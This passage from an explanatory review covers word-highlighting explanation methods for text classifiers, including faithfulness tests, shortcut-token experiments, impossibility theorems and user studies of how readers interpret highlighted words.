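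The methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words or, for comprehensiveness, removed more than about half. Huang and Chan do not know whether the models need more context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, this is a poor result for highlights, which usually colour only a handful of words.

Different tests can also rank the same methods differently. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) applied four faithfulness tests to eight explanation methods on one film-review classifier. The plain gradient came first on both soft measures but last on a test of how fast the classifier's performance falls as the top words are removed. LIME came last on soft comprehensiveness but first on a test that masks the top words, though the differences there were small. The two methods that spread their scores most evenly over the text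 also had the highest soft comprehensiveness, possibly because of the flaw that Huang and Chan describe.

An average can also hide unequal treatment. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) found that the quality of explanations from six methods differed by gender, even when the models had learned from unbiased data. A company that tested only the average quality of its explanations would miss this gap. Some of the gap could come from how the models handle text with missing words, since the paper relies partly on word-removal tests.

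### Classifiers with a known answer

Researchers can check an explanation without deleting words if they already know which words the model uses. LIME's designers trained two models that people can inspect directly, a logistic regression and a decision tree, on reviews of books and DVDs. Each model used at most ten words for any one review. LIME's explanations, also limited to ten words, recovered more than 90% of the words the models used. A simpler method, which removes the most influential words one at a time, did much worse on the decision tree, where changing a single word often has no effect.

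This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, which have the least need for explanation. A logistic regression adds up a value for each word, much as LIME's formula does, and neither model tested used word order. The result is only weak evidence that LIME works on a neural network that processes whole sentences.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* tests such networks using artificial tokens that determine a text's label. The researchers added copies of texts containing these tokens to sets of short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. In the simplest version, a text with "#0" always had one label and a text with "#1" the other. In the second, these tokens determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the label depended on whether "#0" came before or after "#1".

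The researchers then checked that the classifiers had learned the rule. Those trained on the enlarged data correctly labelled almost 100% of new texts containing planted tokens. Classifiers trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so the other words in those texts did not help predict the label. A faithful explanation therefore had to rank the planted tokens highest. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens in the Wikipedia comments that were planted. BERT is a fairly small language model of a type that developers still fine-tune, and an LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text word by word.

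| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: order | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The plain gradient was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM, while integrated gradients, which was meant to improve on it, was the worst for BERT and the best for the LSTM. Using the mask token as the baseline raised integrated gradients' results on BERT to 0.69 for one token and 0.50 for a token in context, but left the result for order at 0.47, and all three were still below LIME's. LIME was the safest choice for someone who didn't know the type of network, but it often missed one of the two tokens when the rule involved a combination.

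Small technical choices also mattered a great deal. The gradient for a token is a vector of numbers, and the researchers used the vector's magnitude as the token's score. When they averaged the numbers instead, positive and negative values cancelled out, and the share of correct top places on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all the datasets. But a magnitude is never negative, so the better version cannot show end-users whether a word raised or lowered the classifier's score.

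A planted token is unusually easy to find because it alone decides the label, whereas real classifiers probably combine many weaker cues. A method that misses planted tokens is therefore unlikely to be reliable on ordinary text, but a method that finds them may still fail there.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, reversed this design and trained classifiers on data with no pattern to learn. Each text was a sequence of 20 tokens, such as a random mixture of full stops and commas, with a random label. The top-scoring token should then appear about equally often in each position. They measured the departure from this on a scale from 0 to 1. For full stops and commas, the plain gradient got 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, a newer model, where it strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated gradients got 0.11 and 0.16, and LIME got 0.23 and 0.07.

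Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal this bias. They were close to zero for all six methods, which is correct in that the models did not depend on any particular token. A person looking at a highlight would still see a top word, and might reasonably assume that it affected the prediction.

Biases were weaker when the classifiers had something to learn. Kamp and colleagues trained the same two models to recognise statements about cause and effect, which they did almost perfectly. Each test text had three sentences, and the researchers tried them in all six orders, so unbiased explanations should have favoured each position equally. The explanations for BERT leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially for texts without a causal statement, while those for ModernBERT were less biased overall.

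### Why human highlights are the wrong answer key

Some researchers score an explanation by its overlap with words that people have marked as justifying the label. This measures plausibility to people, not faithfulness to what the classifier used. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation must also work when the model is wrong. On the town forum, nobody would mark "Karim" as a threatening word, so a highlight that accurately showed the classifier's reliance on the name would score poorly.

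Mihaila and colleagues replaced LIME's broken texts with fluent ones, which improved mainly the plausibility of the explanations. They report large gains in agreement with human highlights. On short film reviews, their method had a 0.681 chance of ranking a word that people had marked above one that they had not, compared with 0.665 for integrated gradients. On a test of faithfulness, the two methods performed comparably.

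An example from Huang and Chan shows how easily a good reason for a label can be confused with what the classifier used. A negative film review contained the phrase "very little positive". Their method coloured the phrase, while others tended to colour "positive" or words near it. The whole phrase is clearly a better reason for a negative label, but that doesn't show which words Llama used.

Researchers also cannot infer that an explanation is faithful from how well people perform with it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show what the classifier used.

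### Different methods, different words

An organisation usually has to choose one explanation method, and that choice can determine which words the reader sees. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* shows four explanations of the same BERT output for a film review that mentions "eastwood". The plain gradient gives that name the highest score, integrated gradients puts it in the middle, and LIME gives it the lowest. Eshuijs and colleagues also compared methods on reviews without planted names. For a review ending in "If so, then God bless Steve Hawkes", a method based on the model's internal components scored "bless" highest, while LIME scored "then" highest.

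Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always ran more than one method on the same output. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree, by which they meant the top words, their order or their signs differed. Most didn't mind if the scores themselves differed, since they knew that LIME and SHAP calculate different things.

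The researchers then applied six methods to an LSTM that sorts news texts by topic, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top places held the same word. This measure is strict, because a word that moves from third to fourth place counts as a mismatch. Two random rankings of 44 words would match in only about 2% of places. Regardless of order, the gradient and a close variant of it shared 61% of their top words, compared with 25% for random choices. The methods' choices are therefore not random, but a reader who sees the five words from one method could easily have seen a different list with another.

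When explanation methods disagree, none of them is necessarily wrong, since they may average over different versions of the text, as with "not bad". But someone reading a highlight can't tell which calculation produced it. Methods that use similar calculations also tend to agree even when they are wrong, so agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

There is some evidence that the method that disagrees most with the others should be trusted less. In the random-label experiments, Kamp and colleagues found that this method was also the most biased towards certain positions in all six comparisons, and towards certain tokens in four. However, the method that disagrees most varies between studies. LIME agreed with the other methods better than SHAP did on the news classifier, but *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found that LIME agreed least with the others on models that summarise news.

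When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either relied on arbitrary rules, such as a favourite method, or admitted to having no solution. Researchers were still working on the problem in late 2026. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) runs five methods on one text classifier to bring out their differences. Krishna and colleagues also note that people can deliberately make explanations misleading.

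### What the impossibility results rule out

Better software might reduce some of these failures, but others follow from the mathematics. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who wants to learn, from a feature's score alone, how a model responds to changes in that feature, such as whether increasing it raises or lowers the output.

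The theorem applies to linear methods that satisfy the completeness axiom. A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, but the theorem does not cover LIME.

For any such method, no rule based on the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a rule recognises one kind of behaviour with a probability of at least *p* in every model that has it, its guaranteed probability of recognising the opposite behaviour is at most 1 − *p*. A user could match these guarantees by ignoring the scores and tossing a suitably weighted coin.

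Two models with a single feature can give that feature the same score but respond differently when it changes slightly. Suppose the feature is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. In model A, the output rises steadily from 0.2 at the baseline to 0.7 at the input. In model B, it rises from 0.2 to 0.9 when the feature reaches 0.8, then falls to 0.7 at the input. Completeness requires a score of 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in both models, yet a slight increase in the feature could raise A's output and lower B's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any score and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both.

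The proof requires that the feature can vary continuously, that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to take such shapes, as ordinary neural networks are. The theorem therefore applies to integrated gradients when the question is about small changes to an embedding, but end-users want to know about words. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to features with more than a few possible values, whereas a word has only two, present and absent.

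Scores for whole words can still fail in the same way. The two "not bad" classifiers from earlier, one of which handled negation while the other treated "bad" as mild praise, had the same pair of Shapley values, 0.3 and 0.1. Deleting "bad" lowers the score by 0.6 in the first classifier and by 0.1 in the second. Anyone predicting that effect from the Shapley value would have to give the same answer for both.

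The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee for all models of a type, and methods might do better on trained models than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but did not test text classifiers. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images.

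*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. "Complete" has a different meaning here, namely that the ranking always puts one feature above the other. Suppose "Karim" almost always appears in the forum's comments together with his surname. One training run may produce a classifier that relies on the first name, and another may produce an equally accurate one that relies on the surname. A ranking that follows each classifier will change after retraining. A ranking that stays the same will be wrong about at least one classifier, and one that treats the names as tied doesn't show which mattered more.

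### Can axioms or a precise question rescue the scores?

The axioms behind integrated gradients and SHAP guarantee that the calculation is consistent, which is useful for dividing up a total, but not that it answers the user's question. Defenders of these methods can reply that the axioms give them a principled basis, which a mere ranking of words lacks. Completeness in particular ensures that the scores account for the whole difference from the baseline. But completeness also forces models A and B to have the same score, and Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the sum of the scores generally has little to do with how a model responds to changes.

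A more promising reply is that attribution fails because the question is vague. "Which words did the classifier use?" could mean many things, but "What would the score be without this word?" has a definite answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness in terms of specific changes like this one. The scores must predict, within a stated margin, what happens when someone makes changes of a stated kind, and the model must have been trained to handle inputs changed in that way. Scores can therefore be faithful for one set of changes and not for another. The training requirement also deals with the broken sentences, because the test counts only if the model has learned to handle gaps.

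Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that users should define their task precisely, and they identify cases where reliable answers are possible. Scores work for linear models, and the plain gradient works for extremely small changes. For other questions, a user can run the model on changed inputs and observe the results, but this can take many runs. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect with over 90% reliability whether a 5% change in ten continuous features alters the output by more than 1%, even for a model whose output cannot change abruptly.

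Testing a single word takes much less computation. The engineer on the town forum can replace "Karim" with "Peter", run the classifier once more and see the score fall from 0.91 to 0.6. That result is a fact about the classifier, and it doesn't depend on a kernel, a baseline or an axiom. But a different name might have given a different score, and the test doesn't show how the score would respond to changes that nobody tried.

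Asking a precise question therefore makes a reliable answer possible but does less to justify the scores, because someone who has run the classifier on the changed text no longer needs a highlight to predict the result. Scores are still useful for suggesting which words to try first, as they were for the quality-assurance team that looked for small edits. The engineer can test a suggestion in seconds. The person who wrote the comment usually cannot run the classifier, and unless he knows about the older comments on Karim, he has no reason to ask about the name.

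## What do lay readers take highlighted words to mean?

Lay readers mostly take darker highlighting to mean that a word is more important, as intended. But how important they think a word is also depends on things unrelated to its score, such as its length and whether they would have considered it important themselves. Highlights can therefore mislead readers even when all the scores are correct.

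### An experiment with random colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English sentences from online reviews. Each word was shaded red, and the strength of the shading supposedly showed how much the word had mattered to a program that judges whether a review is positive or negative. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one randomly chosen word in each sentence was "to the model", giving 7,500 ratings in total.

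The researchers drew the scores behind the colours at random, separately for each participant, instead of taking them from a program, because real scores would have made the results hard to interpret. A working sentiment classifier usually gives "horrible" a high score, so if people rate a dark "horrible" as important, either the colour or the word itself could be the reason. With random scores, the same word is dark for one participant and pale for another, and a full stop is as likely to be dark as an adjective. Schuff and colleagues also point out that a model's real reasons may make no sense to people, so it is useful to test how people read nonsensical scores.

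No shade has a correct rating (a medium red could be a 4 or a 5), so the researchers tested whether words of the same shade received different ratings. They fitted a statistical model that places each rating on a continuous scale and treats it mainly as a sum of curves, one for the colour, one for the word's length and so on. The model also accounts for people who rate everything high or low.

Colour had by far the strongest effect, so participants read the display broadly as intended. But five other factors shifted their ratings. Among words of the same shade, longer ones got higher ratings up to about eight letters, beyond which ratings fell. Words in short sentences got higher ratings than words in long ones, and strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than mild ones. A word's rating dropped if other words in its sentence were darker. Ratings also rose over the session and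 had not levelled off after 150 sentences. A word's frequency, position in the sentence, capitalisation and grammatical role made no detectable difference.

Participants also differed a good deal in how strongly their ratings followed the colour. Two people can therefore see the same highlight and form different ideas of how much a word mattered, even without these other factors.

### German sentences and real scores

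The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings. This time the imaginary program checked facts. Word length, sentence length and the position in the session mattered again, though ratings stopped rising after about half the sentences. The darkness of the other words no longer had a clear effect, but a word's position, capitalization and grammatical role now mattered.

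The German results indicate how large such shifts can be. One point of the seven-point rating corresponds to about 1.7 units on the statistical model's scale. A word in all capitals gained 1.91 units over a lower-case word of the same shade, or roughly one point, though with a wide margin of error. A word with only an initial capital gained 0.41 units, about a quarter of a point. Compared with punctuation marks, expressions of time such as "today" gained 1.70 units and numbers gained 1.39. For word length and the other numerical factors, Schuff and colleagues give curves instead of single figures, and these all span a much narrower range than the curve for colour. A reader is therefore unlikely to mistake a pale word for the most important one just because it is long, but could easily misjudge two words with similar scores.

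A third experiment used colours produced by applying integrated gradients to a real sentiment classifier. Sixty new participants rated words in another 150 review sentences, 50 of them with ordinary colours and the rest with two alternative displays. With the ordinary colours, ratings were affected by word length, the darkness of the other words and, for the first time, how common the word was. The effects of sentence length, sentiment and position in the session were not statistically significant. Real effects may have gone undetected, because the ordinary colours received only about 3,000 ratings, fewer than half as many as in the first experiment.

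### Words next to each other

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the shading of one word changes how important its neighbour looks, for example whether a dark "New" affects "York" in "New York". They used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and again told participants that the program checked facts. They analysed ratings from 64 crowdworkers who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values from a language model.

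The study also checked the earlier results. The table shows which factors significantly affected ratings of coloured words in each of the five experiments. A dash means the researchers reported no result.

| Factor | Reviews, random scores | German, random scores | Reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
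| Position in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Darkness compared with other words | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment | Yes | – | No | – | – |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No | No | No |

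Word length is the only factor with an effect in all five. Jacovi and colleagues write that they also reproduced the effect of capital letters with SHAP values, but their detailed results show no significant effect there (p = 0.71, where values below 0.05 count as significant).

To study how neighbouring words affect a word's rating, the researchers distinguished pairs that belong together from pairs that are merely adjacent. A pair belonged together if it formed a small grammatical unit and its words occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia. With random scores, if the two words belonged together and the right-hand word was moderately dark, its rating shifted towards the colour of the left-hand word. For example, a dark "New" would make a moderately dark "York" seem more important. If the words did not belong together, neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a word seemed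 less important next to a dark one.

With SHAP values, by contrast, only the word to the right had a significant effect, and only when the two words belonged together. It shifted the rating towards its own colour when the rated word was pale, and away from it when the rated word was moderately dark. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is because the SHAP values of adjacent words are related, unlike random scores. Both experiments show that neighbouring words affect ratings, but they don't support a general rule about the direction, and several of the effects were only just significant. The researchers themselves describe the study as a proof that such influence exists.

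Reading a phrase as a unit isn't always a mistake. In the "not bad" example, a reader who lets the colour of "not" influence how they read the colour of "bad" misreads the score for "bad" but may understand the classifier just as well, because the two words form a single meaning. The neighbour effect is therefore partly an argument against scoring each word separately, and Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep doing so.

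### Seeing and believing

Schuff and colleagues suggest three causes for these distortions. The first is that a long word has a larger coloured background than a short one, so it may catch the eye more. *Ten Years Later* (2026), a replication of experiments on colour perception, confirms that people tell colours apart better on larger marks, although this alone doesn't explain why a larger patch should seem more important. The second is that readers judge shades by comparison. One participant gave "Best" a 2 because other words in the sentence were in "deeper shades of red". The third is that in a long sentence with many shades, people may hesitate to give any word a top rating because they can't be sure which red is the darkest possible.

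Another cause is that readers project their own reasoning onto the program. When asked what mattered to the program, they partly answer what would matter to them. This would explain why "horrible" gets a higher rating than a neutral word of the same shade. One participant rated a full stop only 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because it was unclear why a full stop should matter. In *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) found a similar tendency with reading-comprehension programs. When people were asked to predict a weak program's answer without seeing explanations, they gave the correct answer more often than the program's actual answer.

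These readers have some reason to take the word itself into account when they are unsure how to interpret a shade of red, because a good sentiment classifier probably does rely on words like "horrible". But this assumption fails when the classifier is bad. On the town forum, a moderator who expects a program to respond to threats may discount the highlighted "Karim" and assume the classifier responded to "watch his back".

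The third proposed cause is learning during the session. Participants may have started with cautious ratings to leave room for more extreme cases, then adjusted once they had seen the range of colours. Nobody told them whether their ratings were right, so they could get used to the display but could not learn to judge a classifier more accurately. A moderator who sees hundreds of highlights will get used to the colours in the same way, but someone whose comment was removed may see only one.

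The effects of word length, sentence length and the darkness of other words mainly reflect how people see the display. The sentiment effect reflects what people expect a program to use. The high ratings for times and numbers in the fact-checking task probably also reflect expectations, since such details matter for that task. Capital letters could affect perception or expectations, because they are larger and also suggest emphasis. The neighbour effect combines perception with knowledge of the language, since it depends on whether the words form a phrase.

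Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that readers also attribute a human-like purpose to highlights. Readers may think that the program reduced the text to the marked words before deciding, or that it decided first and then marked evidence for its decision. In the first case, the unmarked words played no part, while in the second they may have. Neither account describes LIME, and a reader who assumed the first would wrongly conclude that the unmarked words didn't count.

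### Bars instead of colours

A different display might remove distortions that come from the display itself, so the third experiment by Schuff and colleagues included bar charts, in which each word has its own bar. The bars have a fixed top and bottom, so readers can see what the highest possible score would look like. Long words also get no more space than short ones.

Showing bars instead of colours removed the effect of word length, but not the effect of how common a word was. The researchers had also expected the bars to remove the effect of comparison with other words, but they did not. Ratings were about 0.4 points lower overall with bars than with colours, which was neither better nor worse because there was no correct rating.

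Readers may not like bars, however. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts sorted 1,000 research articles by type of study with the help of a classifier. Its attention weights appeared as background colours, as darker or lighter text, or as bars under the words. For helpfulness, the experts rated the bars between 1.57 and 1.75 out of 5, depending on the type of article, the background colours usually above 2, and the classifier's probability above 4. They also found the bars more frustrating than the background colours (49.4 against 30.3 out of 100).

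These results don't contradict the finding on word length, because people can read a display more accurately and still find it less pleasant to use. The study was also very small, its participants were not lay readers, and they may have found the highlighted words unhelpful because attention weights are a doubtful explanation. But if a company replaced colours with bars, its users might stop looking at the bars.

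### Correcting the colours in advance

The other remedy that Schuff and colleagues tested keeps the colours but adjusts them to offset the expected misreading. It uses the statistical model from their first experiment to estimate each word's distortion:

b = u(s′, x) − u(s, x₀)

Here *u* is the predicted rating on the model's continuous scale, *s* is the word's original score, and *s*′ is the score currently shown. *x* stands for the word's properties, such as length and sentiment, and *x*₀ for those of a reference word. The procedure makes a word paler if *b* is positive, because readers will probably overrate it, and darker if *b* is negative. Each change affects how the other words compare, so the procedure goes through the sentence repeatedly in smaller and smaller steps. In one sentence it made "thanks" paler and "many" darker.

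According to the statistical model, correcting the colours removed most of the distortion, between 76% and 100% in the researchers' examples. The correction worked much less well with people. Ratings no longer changed over the session, which the researchers count as a success, but in this experiment that change had not been significant with the ordinary colours either. Word length still distorted the ratings, though in a different way, and sentence length and sentiment now had significant effects, unlike with the ordinary colours. Ratings also rose by about 0.7 points overall.

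The choice of reference word may be part of the problem. The researchers chose it because its predicted rating was in the middle of a large random sample, and they regard it as an arbitrary but neutral point of comparison. It is 24.6 letters long, but they excluded words of 20 or more letters when fitting the model. The correction therefore relies on predictions for a word longer than any in the data used to fit the model.

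Even a successful correction could show two words with the same score in different shades, so someone who compared the colours with the original scores would think the display was wrong. Correcting for readers' beliefs would be harder still, because people expect different things of a program. Schuff and colleagues suggest that this would require adapting the colours to each reader.

### What people would have marked themselves

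Having people make their own highlights makes it clearer what they expect from one. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and explain why their answers were correct. For some questions they marked words in the passage, and for others they wrote an explanation. The participants produced 156 explanations, 74 highlighted and 82 written.

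Participants marked about 15 words on average. The researchers compared their marks with the scores of two machine methods, integrated gradients and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, for a language model answering the same questions. They measured overlap as the average machine score on the words people marked, so 100% would mean that the machine gave all of those words the top score. The overlap was between 16% and 24%, depending on the method and on whether the person and the model were both right or both wrong. Machine highlights were also more scattered across the passage.

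Sixty of the 82 written explanations also pointed to a place in the text, by copying or paraphrasing the passage. Only six clarified something or contrasted the answer with a wrong one. A low overlap means that lay readers will often see highlights that differ from what they would have marked. It doesn't mean that the machine's scores are wrong, because the researchers had asked the participants for justifications. The gap may be smaller for classifiers, since the answer to a reading question is usually in one place, while a review can be negative throughout.

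Pafla and colleagues then showed explanations to 136 other people, who had to judge whether answers were correct. The researchers told all of them that the explanations came from an AI, and limited the machine highlights to the 15 highest-scoring words to make them look more human. Participants still found the human highlights more helpful, rating them 1.2 points out of 5 above those from integrated gradients, but they were not significantly better at judging the answers with the human highlights. Marking just the answer in the passage did about as well as the human highlights.

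Pafla and colleagues suggest that people approve of a highlight when it marks the words they would have marked themselves, and call this "explanation confirmation bias". They noticed it in themselves when they looked at the machine highlights before the study. The experiment doesn't prove that this bias caused participants to prefer the human highlights, which were also less scattered and so easier to read. But if it did, a highlight that accurately exposes a bad classifier will seem like a bad explanation. The researchers advise designers not to call such displays explanations.

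Some readers are also unsure whether a highlight is about the classifier or the text. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people highlights from a classifier that detects fake reviews, alongside explanations written by a language model. One participant thought the explanation "shows whether the review is good". Another wanted a note next to the highlights on why the words were relevant. Many found the highlights arbitrary and strongly preferred the written explanations. However, the written explanations drew on cues that people use to spot fake reviews, not on the classifier's internal calculations.

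Participants in the rating experiments judged how important a word was without being given a definition of "important", so their ratings don't show what they took it to mean. Someone who answered 6 may have believed that the label would change without the word, that the word made the program more confident, or that the program looked at it first. The experiments also used a single colour, so they don't show whether people correctly read displays like LIME's, in which one colour marks words that count towards a category and another marks words that count against it.

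## Do explanations help people predict or judge the classifier?

Someone who reads a highlight correctly may still learn little about the classifier. Some studies measure whether people can predict the classifier's output for a new text, others whether they notice that an output is wrong, and others only whether they feel that they understand. These results are easy to confuse. A moderator can see that removing "Karim's bakery reopens on Thursday" was a mistake just by reading it, without knowing how the classifier will score the next comment. Someone whose comment was removed may feel that a highlight explains the decision and still be unable to predict the classifier's outputs or notice its mistakes.

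In experiments on text, highlights have rarely improved people's predictions or helped them catch errors. In some experiments, they have made people more willing to accept the output, whether or not it was right.

### Predicting the output for a new text

Forward simulation tests, in which people predict what the model will output, can easily mislead. If people see an explanation of the text they are asked about, the explanation may reveal the answer. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's participants could often guess the category from LIME's top three words, but that doesn't mean they could have predicted the category of another text. People can also do well by guessing the correct label, because a good classifier usually outputs it.

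Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. They worked in person with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the text test, a neural network labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Participants studied 16 excerpts with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new excerpts without looking back. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new excerpts again. The network was wrong on half of the excerpts, so participants who simply gave the correct label for each one would have scored only 50%.

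The test also had a counterfactual version, in which participants saw an excerpt, the network's output and an altered copy of the excerpt. They predicted the output for the copy, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor looks for a few words whose presence almost guarantees the output. The decision boundary method shows a series of edits that ends in a different label. The prototype method uses a classifier that labels each text by its most similar stored example, and shows that example. The composite method combines LIME with these three. They ran the same tests on a table of personal data, where a second network predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The table below gives the change in correct predictions, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations, with both kinds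 of test combined.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Before the explanations, participants were right 62.7% of the time on reviews and 70.7% on income data. Only LIME's gain on income data was statistically significant. The margins of error are wide (for LIME on reviews, from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 11), so the study could have missed a useful effect. But participants also saw the examples a second time, which might have helped them even without explanations.

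The difference between reviews and tables probably has to do with repetition. Every record in the income data has the same few fields, so what someone learns from one explanation applies to the next, but most words in one review do not occur in another.

Highlights can reveal little about the effect of changing a word, as one of the altered excerpts shows. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but it labelled the altered copy, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. LIME had given five words in the original weights below 0.04, on top of a constant of 0.91. The five included all three words that changed, so nothing in the explanation suggested that replacing them would flip the label. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this item were right.

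### Letting people experiment

People may need to experiment with a classifier before an explanation of it makes sense. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 crowdworkers do this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. Their classifiers distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with almost 90% accuracy. People are right about 60% of the time on this task, so participants had few ideas of their own about how to recognize a fake review.

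For each review, participants guessed the classifier's label and then had three minutes to edit the text so that the classifier became less confident or changed its label. They could not change what the review said about the stay. In the 20 practice reviews, highlights appeared after the guess and changed as the participants typed. The 10 test reviews had no highlights. The table shows the results for the BERT-based classifier. The first column covers both practice and test reviews, since participants always guessed before seeing a highlight, and the other two cover only the test reviews.

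| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Labels changed by editing | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Word values from a simpler model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| The same, plus lists of typical words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

None of the explanations significantly improved the guesses. Neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped people edit the test reviews, and LIME's lower figures could be due to chance. Participants had paid some attention to the highlights, since in roughly half of the practice reviews the first word they deleted or replaced was among the top fifth of highlighted words.

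Integrated gradients did help participants while the highlights were on the screen. They changed 23.6% of the labels, compared with 15.0% for participants without explanations. So a highlight can help someone change the text in front of them without teaching them much about the classifier. That might be enough for an author who only wants to get a comment past a filter, but it won't help them judge whether the filter treats people fairly.

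The most useful explanation came from a simpler model that gives each word a fixed value. Arora and colleagues trained it to imitate the BERT classifier, and the two models gave the same label to 88.2% of some 13,700 additional reviews. The researchers highlighted words according to these values and listed the 20 words most typical of each category. Participants who had seen the lists could change far more labels, but they were no better at guessing the label of a new review. Knowing a few words that push the score one way can be enough to change a label, while predicting the label requires weighing everything in the review.

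That sort of weighing up is hard even with few features. Arora and colleagues cite an experiment on property valuations in which people could simulate a model that added up two features, but not one with eight. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people do it. They showed 335 online participants records with five attributes, such as measurements of a wine, and asked them to predict a model's label. One group saw bars showing how strongly each attribute counted for or against a label, another saw bars showing each attribute's importance but not its direction, and a control group saw no explanation.

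People who could see the bars with directions during the test did significantly better than the control group. The researchers inferred each person's likely strategy by fitting models of human reasoning to the answers. Everyone in this condition appeared to add up the bars, except those who seemed to answer at random. Adding up the bars gives good predictions but requires no understanding of how the model treats wine. When the researchers took the bars away, between 32% and 65% of participants, depending on the data, still seemed to estimate each attribute's contribution and add up the estimates. The rest relied on a few attributes that seemed to matter in general. Even without the bars, people who had practised with either kind generally did better than people who had never seen any.

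This is more encouraging than the results on text, but adding up would probably not work as well with text, because a reader would have to add up dozens of shades of colour, with different words each time. Direction also seems to matter. Participants who saw importance without direction used a wider mix of strategies, and many seemed to ignore the bars. Highlights in a single colour also leave out direction.

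### What if the explanation is correct?

The failures on text may have occurred because people cannot use highlights, or because LIME and integrated gradients highlighted the wrong words, as they sometimes do on BERT. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by controlling how correct the explanations were. It used time series (values over time) instead of text so that participants could not rely on what they knew about the subject.

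Each curve wandered up and down at random and contained one planted feature, a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the planted one was hard to find without help. A simulated AI always classified by the planted feature. A heatmap marked where this feature was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. To make the explanations less correct, the researchers shifted the marked stretch sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the planted feature. They divided 200 participants among the four levels of correctness, from 100% to 55%. Each person practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's label for 20 more with the heatmap but without feedback.

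Mean accuracy was 0.690 with fully correct explanations, 0.625 at 85% correctness, 0.544 at 70% and 0.525 at 55%, where chance is 0.5. Accuracy at 70% and 55% was clearly lower than with fully correct explanations, and the two levels did not differ meaningfully from each other. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Below some level of correctness, further errors made no difference because hardly anyone was learning anything.

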